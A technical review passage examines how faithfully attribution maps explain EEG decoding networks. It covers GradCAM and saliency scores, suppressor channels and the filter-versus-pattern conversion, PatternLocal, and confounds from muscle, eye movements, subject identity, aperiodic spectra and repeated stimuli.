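Different methods often give only partly similar maps of the same network. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) found moderate agreement among several methods on which electrodes a depression classifier relied on. The maps were broadly consistent with earlier reports of frontal asymmetry in depression, although that asymmetry is a contested marker. Agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness if they share a calculation. For example, in a linear network with a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT all give the same scores.

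*Beyond Accuracy* compared attribution maps from five foundation models and EEGNet, mainly using AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. For hand and foot movements, the maps often highlighted central electrodes, as expected. For imagined hand movements, the maps from LaBraM, NeuroRVQ and EEGNet, but not REVE or CBraMod, also highlighted frontal electrodes, which could reflect eye movements.

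AttnLRP was numerically unstable in BrainOmni and NeuroRVQ, so the researchers used gradient times input for both. BrainOmni's maps were the most diffuse, which could be due to the model or the method. The method alone does not explain the diffuseness, because it produced sharply focused maps for NeuroRVQ. The researchers consider a plausible map necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model.

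### Resemblance to the EEG

Another way to judge a map is by how closely it resembles the recording. In *What does my network learn?*, Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025) trained EEGNet and ResNet, a network from image recognition, to tell which of three images a person had seen and, on a second dataset, whether a person had just heard a tone. They defined an interpretability score as the correlation between a map and the absolute amplitude of the EEG, calculated it over time, and took each person's highest value. The table shows the average scores.

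| Map | EEGNet, images | ResNet, images | EEGNet, tones | ResNet, tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GradCAM, early layer | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GradCAM, intermediate layer | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| GradCAM, late layer | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The researchers conclude that EEGNet's features are easier to interpret than ResNet's and that early layers are good candidates for GradCAM. But a method that returned the absolute amplitude of the EEG without using the network would score a perfect 1.

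Early-layer GradCAM comes close to doing this in EEGNet. The first layer filters each electrode's signal over time, so each feature map is the EEG $x$ after filtering with some kernel $h_k$. GradCAM adds up these maps with weights $\alpha_k$:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,(h_k * x) = \Big(\sum_k \alpha_k h_k\Big) * x$$

Here $*$ stands for filtering, so the right-hand side is the original EEG passed through a single combined filter. Training affects the filter, but the result is a filtered copy of the input even if all the weights are random.

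GradCAM then sets the negative values to zero, which lowers the score but doesn't eliminate it. If the voltages across the scalp follow a bell curve at some moment, a copy of them with the negative values set to zero has a correlation of about 0.52 with the absolute amplitudes. Taking the highest value from about 190 time points, as in the image data, would raise the score further. EEGNet's 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that the map reflects anything the network learned.

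The zeros occur because EEGNet's second layer combines all the electrodes, so after that layer GradCAM gives every electrode the same score. A map with no differences between electrodes cannot correlate with the pattern of voltages across the scalp. The values were actually around $10^{-16}$, which is typical of rounding errors. ResNet does not combine the electrodes in this way, and its later layers still scored about 0.5.

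Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues acknowledge that early layers partly resemble the EEG because they are closest to the input. They also point out that a low score does not mean that a network has learned something irrelevant. A faithful map can score badly if, for example, the largest voltages come from the visual cortex but the network uses only a small rhythm over the motor cortex. The map should then be nearly blank where the EEG is strongest.

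Their tone experiment gives a better clue about faithfulness because it compares maps of stretches with and without a response to a sound. The saliency maps of the silent stretches looked much like those of the stretches after the tone, with similar timing and electrodes. This fits Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal's finding that saliency is not specific to the class. GradCAM's early-layer maps did differ, but so did the EEG, so a filtered copy of it would show the same difference. To separate what the networks learned from what the maps copy from the EEG, the researchers could also calculate the score for untrained networks and subtract it, as Schirrmeister and colleagues did with their correlation maps.

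## Why an electrode can matter to the network without carrying the signal

A map can describe a network correctly and still highlight an electrode that records nothing about the movement, because the network may use that electrode to remove noise from the others. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. It is unrelated to the label but improves decoding. Suppressors are likely in EEG because volume conduction spreads each source of noise over many electrodes.

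### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two channels. The first records the signal of interest $s$ plus a strong distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second records only the distractor:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers $s$ exactly, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains no signal.

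These weights are a spatial filter, which extracts a source. A pattern describes how strongly the source appears in each channel, like the coefficients $a_{ek}$ in the first section's volume conduction formula. The pattern of $s$ is $(1, 0)$. A filter's weights depend on both the source and the noise because it must pick up one and cancel the other.

For a filter $w$ with output $y = w^\top x$, the pattern is

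$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Each entry of $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance between one channel and the output. If $s$ and $d$ are unrelated and have variances of 1 and 4, the output is $s$, its variance is 1, and

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

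The best weight for a suppressor can even be larger than the weight for the channel with the signal. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues give the best weights for two channels when only the first carries the signal. The noise in the channels has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The weight on the second channel is $-c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ times the weight on the first. It is zero if the noise is uncorrelated, and large if the noise is strongly correlated and the second channel is less noisy than the first. In an example from the 2013 paper, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. Including it raises the correlation between the output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

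Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues also compared filters and patterns on real EEG from a person relaxing with closed eyes. They extracted five components with a strong alpha rhythm. All five filters had their largest weights over the centre of the scalp, but three of the rhythms came from the back of the head. Someone who looked only at the filters could have mistaken visual alpha for motor alpha. The patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the scalp field of a single brain source, while the filters had correlations of 0.27 to 0.56.

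Forcing most of a filter's weights to zero makes the filter look simpler but does not turn it into a pattern. In simulations with 64 channels, these filters had a correlation of 0.65 with the true pattern, while the converted patterns reached at least 0.96.

### What the conversion leaves out

For a decoder fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the label. Like the envelope-class maps, this covariance can be calculated without a decoder. A pattern shows where the decoded signal appears, but not which electrodes the decoder combines to extract it.

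Errors in the decoder also carry over into the pattern. If the weights are $(1, -0.5)$, the output is $s + 0.5d$ and the pattern is $(1.5, 1)$. The second channel now appears in the pattern because half of the distractor remains in the output. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues therefore recommend checking the decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

### The same problem with band power

Suppose that a network's output is the average power of $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where all signals have a mean of zero. If we scale channel $i$ by $1+e$, the power becomes

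$$\mathrm{Var}(y + e\,w_i x_i) = \mathrm{Var}(y) + 2e\,w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, y) + e^2 w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i)$$

For small $e$, the last term is negligible, and the change is $e$ times $2w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,y)$. This coefficient equals the filter weight times the pattern entry times $2\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$. The table shows this coefficient for four filters, again with variances of 1 for $s$ and 4 for $d$. The last column gives the power before and after setting the second channel to zero.

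| Weights | Output $y$ | Pattern | Coefficients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Power with and without $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $s + d$ | (1, 0.8) | 10 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| (1, −0.5) | $s + 0.5d$ | (1.5, 1) | 6 and −2 | 2 and 5 |
| (1, −1) | $s$ | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 5 |
| (1, −1.5) | $s - 0.5d$ | (−0.5, −1) | −2 and 6 | 2 and 5 |

With weights of $(1, -0.5)$, the noise channel's coefficient has the opposite sign to the signal channel's, because strengthening the noise channel cancels more of the distractor and so lowers the power. With weights of $(1, -1)$, the noise channel's coefficient is zero, because a small change in either direction leaves only a tiny amount of noise in the output. But removing the channel raises the power from 1 to 5. Small perturbations can therefore miss a channel that the network needs to suppress noise.

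If the filter subtracts too much, the signs reverse, and the signal channel gets the smaller, negative coefficient. So neither the size nor the sign of a coefficient is enough to tell which channel contains the signal.

The coefficient can be zero even if each electrode adds its own noise and the network cannot cancel the noise completely, because a least-squares filter's output is always uncorrelated with a channel unrelated to the target. A clearly negative coefficient at a pure noise channel therefore suggests that the network cancels less noise than it could, perhaps because it had too little training data or because training penalized large weights.

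### Positive alpha values for the right hand

Schirrmeister and colleagues suspected noise cancellation, and this calculation shows how it could produce the positive alpha values on the right side of the deep ConvNet's perturbation map for the right hand.

Let $x_1$ be an electrode over the left motor cortex and $x_2$ one over the right, and let $d$ be alpha from the visual cortex that reaches both. Since weak alpha on the left is evidence for the right hand, the output is minus the power of $y$. With weights of $(1, -0.5)$, the coefficients are −6 on the left and +2 on the right. The right electrode's coefficient is positive even though, in this example, the electrode records only noise. The additive noise used for the original map changes the relative sizes of the coefficients but not their signs.

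Electrodes on the right side could also contribute real evidence. Left-hand movement lowers alpha mainly on the right, so strong alpha there makes left-hand movement less likely and could reasonably raise the network's output for the right hand. The perturbation map would look much the same in either case.

Changing a whole source, rather than one electrode at a time, could separate the two explanations. In the noise-cancelling example, scaling $d$ by $1+e$ in both channels turns $y$ into $s + 0.5(1+e)d$. This raises the power of $y$ by about $2e$ and so lowers the output for "right hand". Strengthening an independent source can only add power to $y$, so it can't raise the output. If strengthening alpha from the right motor cortex at all electrodes together still raises the output for "right hand", noise cancellation alone cannot explain the positive value. The test first requires a good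 estimate of each source's pattern on the scalp.

### Explanation methods that highlight suppressors

Many attribution methods give suppressors importance too. For the power example, gradient times input, summed over the two channels' voltages and averaged over time, gives exactly the coefficients in the table. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a range of methods on a problem with two features and correlated noise, and most of them give the suppressor non-zero importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LRP and integrated gradients among the methods that do this, along with LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around one input, and SHAP, which uses game theory to divide an output among the features.

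In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in practice. They generated 8 by 8 pixel images with a signal in the two left corners and a distractor in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner contained the distractor but no signal. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of these images and scored each explanation method by how well it separated the signal pixels from the rest.

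Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME, LRP and SHAP highlighted the upper right corner. LRP gave it much more importance than the lower left corner, which contained the signal without the distractor. LIME's median AUC was only about 0.6, while pattern-based methods came close to 1. Pattern-based methods did well partly because a pixel counted as important if it was related to the label, and a linear pattern estimates this relationship. The test is therefore more informative about the other methods' failures than about this success.

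The results are no better for non-linear problems. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) applied sixteen explanation methods to three kinds of classifier, including a ConvNet, trained to recognise shapes on noisy backgrounds. Many explanations were not significantly better than random maps or simple edge detectors, which do not use the classifier. Different classifiers trained on the same problem could also produce very different explanations.

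### Whether a suppressor should count as important

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically related to the label. Otherwise, a doctor might reject a sound network because its map highlights something irrelevant to the disease, or a scientist might mistake a suppressor for a new marker. Their example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a network can diagnose the disease better by adjusting for age, and an explanation that highlights age could wrongly suggest that age affects the risk.

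The reply is that a suppressor is a correct answer to the question of what the network uses. A network that subtracts $x_2$ depends on it, and its output would change greatly if that electrode came loose. A map that left out $x_2$ would therefore mislead an engineer who wants to remove electrodes from a cap. A map that includes $x_2$ is wrong only if it is read as showing where the brain produces the signal. Haufe and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge that a developer may want to find every feature a model uses in order to remove the others, and the 2013 paper describes the weights on noise channels as necessary for good decoding rather than as errors.

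Using a feature can mean responding to an electrode's recording or to a source. With weights of $(1, -1)$, a stronger heartbeat would change both channels equally and leave the output the same, but changing only the recording at $x_2$ would change the output. The network therefore uses the electrode but does not respond to the heartbeat. Much of the disagreement comes from treating electrodes and sources as the same thing. An electrode's importance depends on how the network extracts the signal, while predictions from physiology concern the sources.

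Requiring each feature to be related to the label can also exclude features that are informative only in combination. For example, the phase shift between two channels in Rodriguez and colleagues' synthetic signals may not be detectable from either channel alone. Similarly, in one of the *XAI-TRIS* problems, two shapes have the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other, so no single pixel is related to the class. Clark and colleagues still count these pixels as important because their definition also includes features that determine the class by construction.

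Testing features in combination would not solve the problem, because suppressors would also pass. If $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, we can recover $s$ exactly by subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$. Distinguishing a suppressor from a feature that carries part of a joint signal therefore requires some knowledge of how the recording arose, such as which sources reach which electrodes.

### Where the conversion works in a deep network

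The conversion from filter to pattern applies to any part of a network whose output is a weighted sum of the input voltages. This covers the filters over time and over electrodes, up to the squaring step in the shallow ConvNet and up to the first exponential linear unit in the deep ConvNet. *Semi-supervised generative and discriminative adversarial learning for motor imagery-based brain–computer interface* notes that studies often display such convolution weights as they are, although the weights correspond to spatial filters and do not directly describe the underlying patterns.

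The two layers together combine voltages from several electrodes at several moments, so computing their pattern requires the covariance between their combined output and each electrode's voltage at each time lag. In EEGNet, each spatial filter receives the output of only one temporal filter, so it is enough to filter the recordings with that temporal filter and then apply the formula to the filtered electrode signals.

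After the squaring step, the conversion no longer recovers how a source appears on the scalp. The power at an electrode that records two sources contains the product of the sources as well as their separate powers:

$$(s+d)^2 = s^2 + 2sd + d^2$$

One can still convert the weights of a linear classifier that receives band power from each electrode. The result shows where band power varies with the classifier's output, but Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues caution that linear models of non-linearly processed EEG cannot recover the true brain sources.

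For non-linear models, they suggest predicting the data from the model's output instead. The correlation maps in the third section do something similar. If an electrode stands out in a perturbation map but not in a correlation map, it may be a suppressor.

*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts the weights of linear decoders of magnetic brain recordings into patterns, but keeps only their absolute values because the signs can depend on arbitrary choices, such as how the classes are labelled. For movement, it is better to fix the order of the classes and keep the sign, because absolute values would not distinguish a fall in alpha power from a rise.

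### Correcting explanations of non-linear networks

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the conversion to non-linear networks with a method called PatternLocal. It explains one input at a time:

1. Simplify the input, for example by grouping neighbouring pixels.
2. Fit a linear model with weights $w$ that approximates the network around this input, as LIME does.
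3. Apply the linear model to the training examples, which gives an output $\tilde{y}$ for each, and give more weight to examples close to the input.
4. Calculate the pattern from these weighted examples:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

Here $x$ is the simplified input, and $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when few examples are nearby. The method uses the output $\tilde{y}$ instead of the true label because the label would describe the task rather than the network.

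They illustrate it with three channels, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d is noise and the label depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best decoder multiplies $x_1 - x_3$ by $x_2 + x_3$. When $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, its gradient is proportional to $(1, 2, 1)$, so $x_3$ looks as important as $x_1$ even though it contains only noise. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ have equal variances, the conversion changes the gradient to $(1, 2, 0)$.

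This derivation assumes that the covariances near the input are the same as in the whole dataset, which is not true for a small neighbourhood. Take the two-channel example with weights of $(1, -1)$ and normally distributed signals, and weight the training examples by a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$ in each channel. With $\lambda = 0$, the noise channel's score relative to the signal channel's is then

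$$\frac{a_2}{a_1} = -\frac{4}{4+\tau^2}$$

For $\tau = 10$, the ratio is about −0.04, so the suppressor almost disappears. For $\tau = 1$, it is −0.8, close to the original filter's −1. The correction therefore works only if the neighbourhood is wide compared with the noise, but the linear model may no longer describe the network well over a wide neighbourhood.

On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on most of the non-linear problems. When the shapes could move and rotate on a background of correlated noise, it still beat the other explanation methods, but edge detectors did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the known correct answers, which makes the comparison fair, but real EEG has no such answers to use when choosing the neighbourhood.

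PatternLocal also assumes that a feature means roughly the same thing in every example. This assumption suits brain scans taken from a standard angle, but it fits raw EEG voltages poorly because the phase of a rhythm differs from trial to trial. Band power at each electrode would be a more suitable input, but the resulting pattern of power could not be traced back to a source as a voltage pattern can.

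## When the match comes from muscles, eyes, the person or the stimulus

A suppressor can make a map hard to interpret, but a network that uses the suppressor may still be decoding brain activity. A confound is more serious because it varies with the label, so a network can decode it instead of the brain activity of interest. Some confounds also share the frequencies and electrodes of the predicted rhythms. A more faithful map does not help with these, since it would only show more accurately how the network decodes, say, muscle tension. Researchers need tests that change either the confound or the brain signal while leaving the other unchanged.

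### Muscles

EEG electrodes sit on or near the muscles of the forehead, temples, jaw and neck, which produce electrical signals when they contract. According to the review *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG*, these signals peak at about 30–40 Hz for the muscle that wrinkles the brow, 50–60 Hz for a chewing muscle and around 100 Hz for muscles of the neck and upper back. They start at about 15 Hz, so they overlap with both beta and high gamma. The signal from even a weak contraction can reach electrodes near the top of the head and add a beta peak that looks like a brain rhythm.

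The best measurements of this overlap come from paralysed volunteers. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (Pope, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of six healthy people resting with their eyes closed, before and during paralysis. A drug blocked all their muscles for about an hour while they were on a ventilator. Dividing the power before paralysis by the power during it shows how much the muscles add at each electrode and frequency.

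Between 50 and 100 Hz, muscle activity was 5 to 200 times as strong as brain activity over much of the scalp. In the beta range, power was about twice as high with working muscles as without them, and the ratio was higher away from the top of the head. Muscle activity had little effect below 20 Hz. The volunteers were resting with their heads supported, so recordings from people who sit upright and move their hands probably contain more muscle contamination.

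If muscle power at an electrode is 20 times brain power, a 10% rise in the brain's high gamma power raises the total by only about 0.5%. A 0.5% rise in muscle power has the same effect. Constant muscle tension would only add noise, but tension can depend on the task. *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) examined 98 people doing mental tasks to test whether muscle activity increases with difficulty and with the need to move. As its title indicates, thinking increased the muscle activity (EMG) in the recordings.

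Pope and colleagues also compared ways of removing muscle activity. Independent component analysis (ICA) splits a recording into statistically independent signals, and researchers discard those that look like muscle activity. ICA cleaned the beta range at nearly all electrodes but left the gamma range heavily contaminated.

The surface Laplacian worked much better near the top of the head. In its simplest form, it subtracts the average of the $n$ neighbouring electrodes from each electrode:

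$$L_e = x_e - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

Activity from a distant muscle reaches an electrode and its neighbours about equally, so most of it cancels. A source directly below the electrode is stronger there, so part of it remains. With this method, the central scalp had little or no contamination up to 100 Hz, but electrodes at the edge stayed contaminated because they have muscles underneath.

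To apply this to a decoder, researchers can compute the Laplacian from all electrodes, keep only the central ones and retrain the network. Otherwise, the network could still decode muscle activity from the edge electrodes. If the retrained network still uses high gamma, muscles are an unlikely explanation. As a rule of thumb for maps, Pope and colleagues also suggest assuming that an effect above 25 Hz comes from muscles if it grows stronger away from the top of the head.

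### How Schirrmeister and colleagues dealt with artifacts

Schirrmeister and colleagues took several precautions with the High-Gamma Dataset, not all of which reduce muscle artifacts. The shielded room and low-noise amplifiers reduce electrical interference from outside and from the equipment, but they don't reduce signals from the participant's muscles, which arise inside the room.

The choice of movements was more useful, because tapping fingers and clenching toes require little activity from muscles close to the trunk, such as those of the shoulders. Participants also kept still, looked at a fixed point, and blinked and swallowed only between trials.

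Afterwards, the researchers discarded a trial only if some electrode exceeded ±800 µV, a limit that most blinks and nearly all muscle activity stay well below. They kept trials with smaller artifacts because they thought these might still contain useful brain signals. They relied on the maps to verify that the networks had learned to classify brain signals and not artifacts.

The gamma maps are fairly good evidence that the signal came from the brain rather than from muscles, because their pattern changed with the body part as physiology predicts. A match this specific is stronger evidence than a general rise in gamma. Tension in the neck or shoulders would more likely show up at the edge of the scalp, and perhaps on the same side as the moving hand.

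The networks used for the maps received all the electrodes, while those used for the published accuracies received only the 44 over the motor cortex. The networks in the maps could therefore more easily have used muscle signals from the edge of the scalp, which makes their focus on the center of the scalp more convincing. Using all the electrodes lowered accuracy for both the ConvNets and FBCSP. If muscle signals at the edge had been a strong clue to the movement, accuracy should have risen, unless the extra inputs caused enough overfitting to hide the gain.

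However, the published maps average over people. If one participant tensed their jaw during one class, the network trained on that person could have used the muscle signal without visibly changing the average. The scalp maps also cover only alpha, beta and gamma amplitudes, so they cannot rule out slow signals from the eyes.

### Eyes

The front of the eyeball is electrically positive relative to the back, so the voltage at nearby electrodes shifts when the eyes turn. A look to the left or right shifts it in opposite directions on the two sides of the forehead. If an experiment makes people look in a different direction for each class, a network can therefore identify the class from eye movements alone.

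Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, found a clear case of decoding from eye movements. An earlier study had reported 94% accuracy for ten classes when participants wrote the characters of "HELLO, WORLD!" in separate boxes on a tablet while looking at it. Ravishankar and colleagues kept only one independent component, which followed horizontal eye movements, and still reached 85.6%.

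This shows that eye movements were sufficient, but the original decoder could still have used hand movements. To check, Ravishankar and colleagues ran a second test. They trained a decoder on all the letters but included the letter L only from the first word, then tested it on the L in the second word. The hand movement was the same and only the position differed, yet the decoder did no better than chance. A decoder of eye position would also fail, because the L in "WORLD" is between R and D, far from the two Ls in the first word.

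In another study, participants watched their letters appear on a screen as they traced them, and a decoder identified which of 26 letters they were tracing 31% of the time. Gamma power at frontal electrodes contributed most to the decoding, not activity over the motor cortex. Ravishankar and colleagues consider this a warning sign of eye movements, which fits the review's finding that activity from the muscles that turn the eyes peaks near 65 Hz.

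A frontal spot on a map doesn't prove that the network is decoding eye movements, because it could be using the frontal electrodes to cancel eye signals elsewhere. Decoding from the suspect electrodes alone can rule this out, since electrodes useful only for cancelling carry no information about the label by themselves. Ravishankar and colleagues did this for a third dataset, in which people traced letters in the air and an earlier decoder had identified about 45% of them. Using only five electrodes that often pick up eye and shoulder movements, they identified about 24% of the letters, compared with 3.8% by chance.

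The five electrodes must therefore carry information about the letter, but that information need not come from artifacts. Some of the 24% could come from the visual cortex's response to the letter, because one of the electrodes, P8, lies towards the back of the head and participants started tracing as soon as the letter appeared on the screen.

### What a 4 Hz filter can and cannot remove

The organisers of BCI Competition IV had asked entrants to take special care not to decode eye signals. Schirrmeister and colleagues responded by repeating their experiments with a third-order Butterworth filter at 4 Hz, which passes this fraction of the power at frequency $f$:

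$$|H(f)|^2 = \frac{1}{1 + (4/f)^6}$$

The high-pass filter passes 0.02% of the power at 1 Hz, 1.5% at 2 Hz, half at 4 Hz and 98% at 8 Hz, so a slow drift of the eyes towards an arrow almost disappears from the signal.

A quick eye movement is harder to filter out because it produces a voltage step, which contains power at all frequencies. Filtering leaves a brief deflection whose sign still shows which way the eyes moved. The 65 Hz activity of the eye muscles passes through the filter almost unchanged.

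The filter also removes slow brain signals. Ravishankar and colleagues cite earlier work that found useful information about handwriting between 0.3 and 3 Hz. They suggest this is why MIRepNet, a foundation model pretrained on movement data filtered to 8–30 Hz, stayed at chance on their handwriting data. A drop in accuracy after filtering could therefore mean the decoder has lost eye signals or slow brain signals. The High-Gamma Dataset does not pose this problem, because decoders tested on it hardly needed the low frequencies.

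Ravishankar and colleagues doubt that any cleaning can fix a confounded recording, because classifiers will almost always find what is left of the confound. They recommend changing the experiment instead. In their dataset, four people looked at a fixed cross while writing one of four letters on a tablet they could not watch. Each letter disappeared from the screen 400–600 ms before the signal to start writing.

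With these changes, EEGNet identified 41.3% of the letters, where chance is 25%. Accuracy fell to 32.4% when the decoder did not receive the exact time the hand started to move, and was 28.8% for imagined writing. A separate study with a similarly careful design reached about 26% for ten letters, far below the 94% for the ten classes of "HELLO, WORLD!".

The evidence that EEGNet used the motor cortex is weaker than the evidence that it did not use the eyes. The motor cortex evidence is a GradCAM map for one letter in one person, which highlighted an area slightly left of the midline. GradCAM maps of EEGNet are mostly filtered copies of the input.

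### The person

People's EEGs differ so much that networks can use them to recognise individuals. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a ConvNet that identified which of 40 people a recording came from 62.6% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. In movement decoding, knowing who the person is does not reveal the label, because everyone performs every movement. In diagnosis, each person has only one label, so a network can memorise who is ill. Accuracy can exceed 95% when recordings from the same person are in both the training and the test data, but drop to about 60% on new people.

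Lin and colleagues show how large the effect can be in a chronic stress dataset of 70 recordings from 17 people, 14 of whom had the same label in all their recordings. An earlier evaluation of a foundation model, with the same people in the training and test data, had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90. When Lin and colleagues tested three foundation models on new people, the models scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than chance. The 0.90 was the best of four random splits and the worst gave 0.67, so the usual inflation was probably smaller than the gap between 0.90 and the scores on new people.

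They then measured how much of the models' internal activity reflects identity. Let $h_i$ be the activity for one five-second window, $m_c$ the mean activity for person $c$, who has $n_c$ windows, and $m$ the overall mean. The share of the variance that lies between people is

$$f_{\text{person}} = \frac{\sum_c n_c \lVert m_c - m\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - m\rVert^2}$$

Even random activity gives a share above zero, because the means of small groups differ by chance. With $S$ people and $N$ windows, the expected share is $(S-1)/(N-1)$. The table compares this expected share with the results for LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE.

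| Task | Share from identity | Expected by chance | Ratio | Share after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 27–30% | 2.05% | 13–15 | 45–60% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 46–59% | 0.66% | 70–89 | 79–82% |
| Sleep deprivation | 31–39% | 0.83% | 37–47 | 49–51% |
| Stress | 18–21% | 0.29% | 63–71 | 53–81% |

The share from identity was 13 to 89 times the chance level in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but these ratios depend heavily on the number of windows. The stress dataset has the smallest share from identity but one of the largest ratios, because its 4,421 windows come from only 14 people. The shares are easier to compare, and they are much larger than the 0.5% to 6.6% that the task labels accounted for. The Alzheimer's disease dataset has only one recording per person, so its share from identity also includes the effect of how the electrodes sat that day.

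Fine-tuning on the task increased the share from identity in all 12 cases, by 10 to 63 percentage points, even though it should have made the models focus on the label. The share from the label rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points for the two tasks with an established EEG marker, and changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points for the other two. These ranges overlap slightly, between 0.6 and 0.8 points, although Lin and colleagues write that they do not. The contrast is still clear, but it rests on only four datasets.

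Information about a person's identity can also lower decoding accuracy when it does not reveal the label. Lin and colleagues used concept erasure to remove the directions that distinguish people. In a PhysioNet dataset of real and imagined movements, this raised the accuracy of linear probes by 17.5 points for LaBraM, 8.3 for CBraMod and 26.7 for REVE. For mental arithmetic, the gains were 6 to 12 points. The erasure seems to have used unlabelled recordings from the test participants too, so a new user might have to provide some recordings before benefiting. Erasure was also incomplete. On the sleep-deprivation data, a nonlinear probe still identified the person from REVE's activity 56% of the time.

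Testing on new people prevents a network from succeeding by memorising individuals, but it can still succeed by using incidental differences between the groups. If the patients are older than the controls, a network that responds to age will do well on new people from the same study. When a condition can change, as with sleep deprivation, researchers can record everyone in both states. This isn't possible with a dementia diagnosis, so Lin and colleagues recommend checking the features against independent physiological evidence. Matching the groups for age and testing on patients from another hospital would also help.

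### A change in the background that looks like a rhythm

The aperiodic component differs between people, which is why removing it made them harder to identify from LaBraM and CBraMod in the test described earlier. After its removal, probes on the two models still identified people 58% to 83% of the time, where chance was at most about 7%. The aperiodic component is therefore only one of several signs of identity.

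It is especially troublesome for a check based on band power. On a logarithmic scale, the spectrum of background and peaks from the first section is

$$\log_{10} P(f) = b - \chi \log_{10} f + G(f)$$

where $b$ is the background's overall level, $\chi$ its steepness and $G(f)$ the peaks. The difference between two people or conditions is then

$$\log_{10}\frac{P_1(f)}{P_2(f)} = \Delta b - \Delta\chi\,\log_{10} f + \Delta G(f)$$

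Power can differ in every band even when the rhythms are the same and $\Delta G$ is zero.

In an invented example, the exponent $\chi$ falls by 0.3 and the power at 30 Hz stays the same, so power at frequency $f$ changes by a factor of $(f/30)^{0.3}$. It falls by 28% at 10 Hz and by 11% at 20 Hz, and rises by 34% at 80 Hz. These are the directions of change expected from physiology in the alpha, beta and high gamma bands during movement. A researcher could count three matches when only the slope had changed.

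Plotting the log ratio of the two spectra against log frequency can show whether the background or a rhythm changed. A change in the background gives a straight line, while a change in a rhythm gives a bump at the rhythm's frequency. Average power in three bands is too coarse to show the difference. Researchers can find out which of the two a network uses by altering the peaks and the background separately, as both Lin and colleagues and Bindra and Panwar did.

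Muscle power is spread more evenly across frequencies than brain power, so muscle tension flattens the spectrum. Lin and colleagues fitted the aperiodic component between 1 and 45 Hz, a range that includes muscle activity. The component could therefore identify people partly by how tense their forehead or jaw usually is.

### The stimulus

In perception experiments, a network may learn to recognise particular stimuli rather than their category. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examines a dataset in which ten people saw each of 72 images 72 times. The images came from six categories, such as human faces and fruit. The paper reports that 18 of the 19 papers that had used the dataset tested decoders on new responses to the same images as in training.

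To measure the effect, they tested each trained decoder both on new responses to images from the training data and on responses to new images. They also sorted the images into 12 meaningless categories, each with one image from every real category. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent. Chance is 16.7% for the real categories and 8.3% for the meaningless ones.

| Decoder | Real categories, same images | Real categories, new images | Meaningless categories, same images | Meaningless categories, new images |
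|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow ConvNet | 37.7 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| Deep ConvNet | 43.5 | 38.9 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| EEGNet | 49.2 | 42.9 | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| ADCNN | 51.3 | 43.3 | 19.5 | 8.5 |

Eight decoders from the affected papers, including ADCNN, had accuracies that were 4.5 to 7.9 points too high. The abstract's upper limit of 7.4 leaves out ADCNN. More accurate decoders tended to have more inflated scores, so the confound can also change which design looks best. Still, the decoders kept most of their above-chance accuracy with new images.

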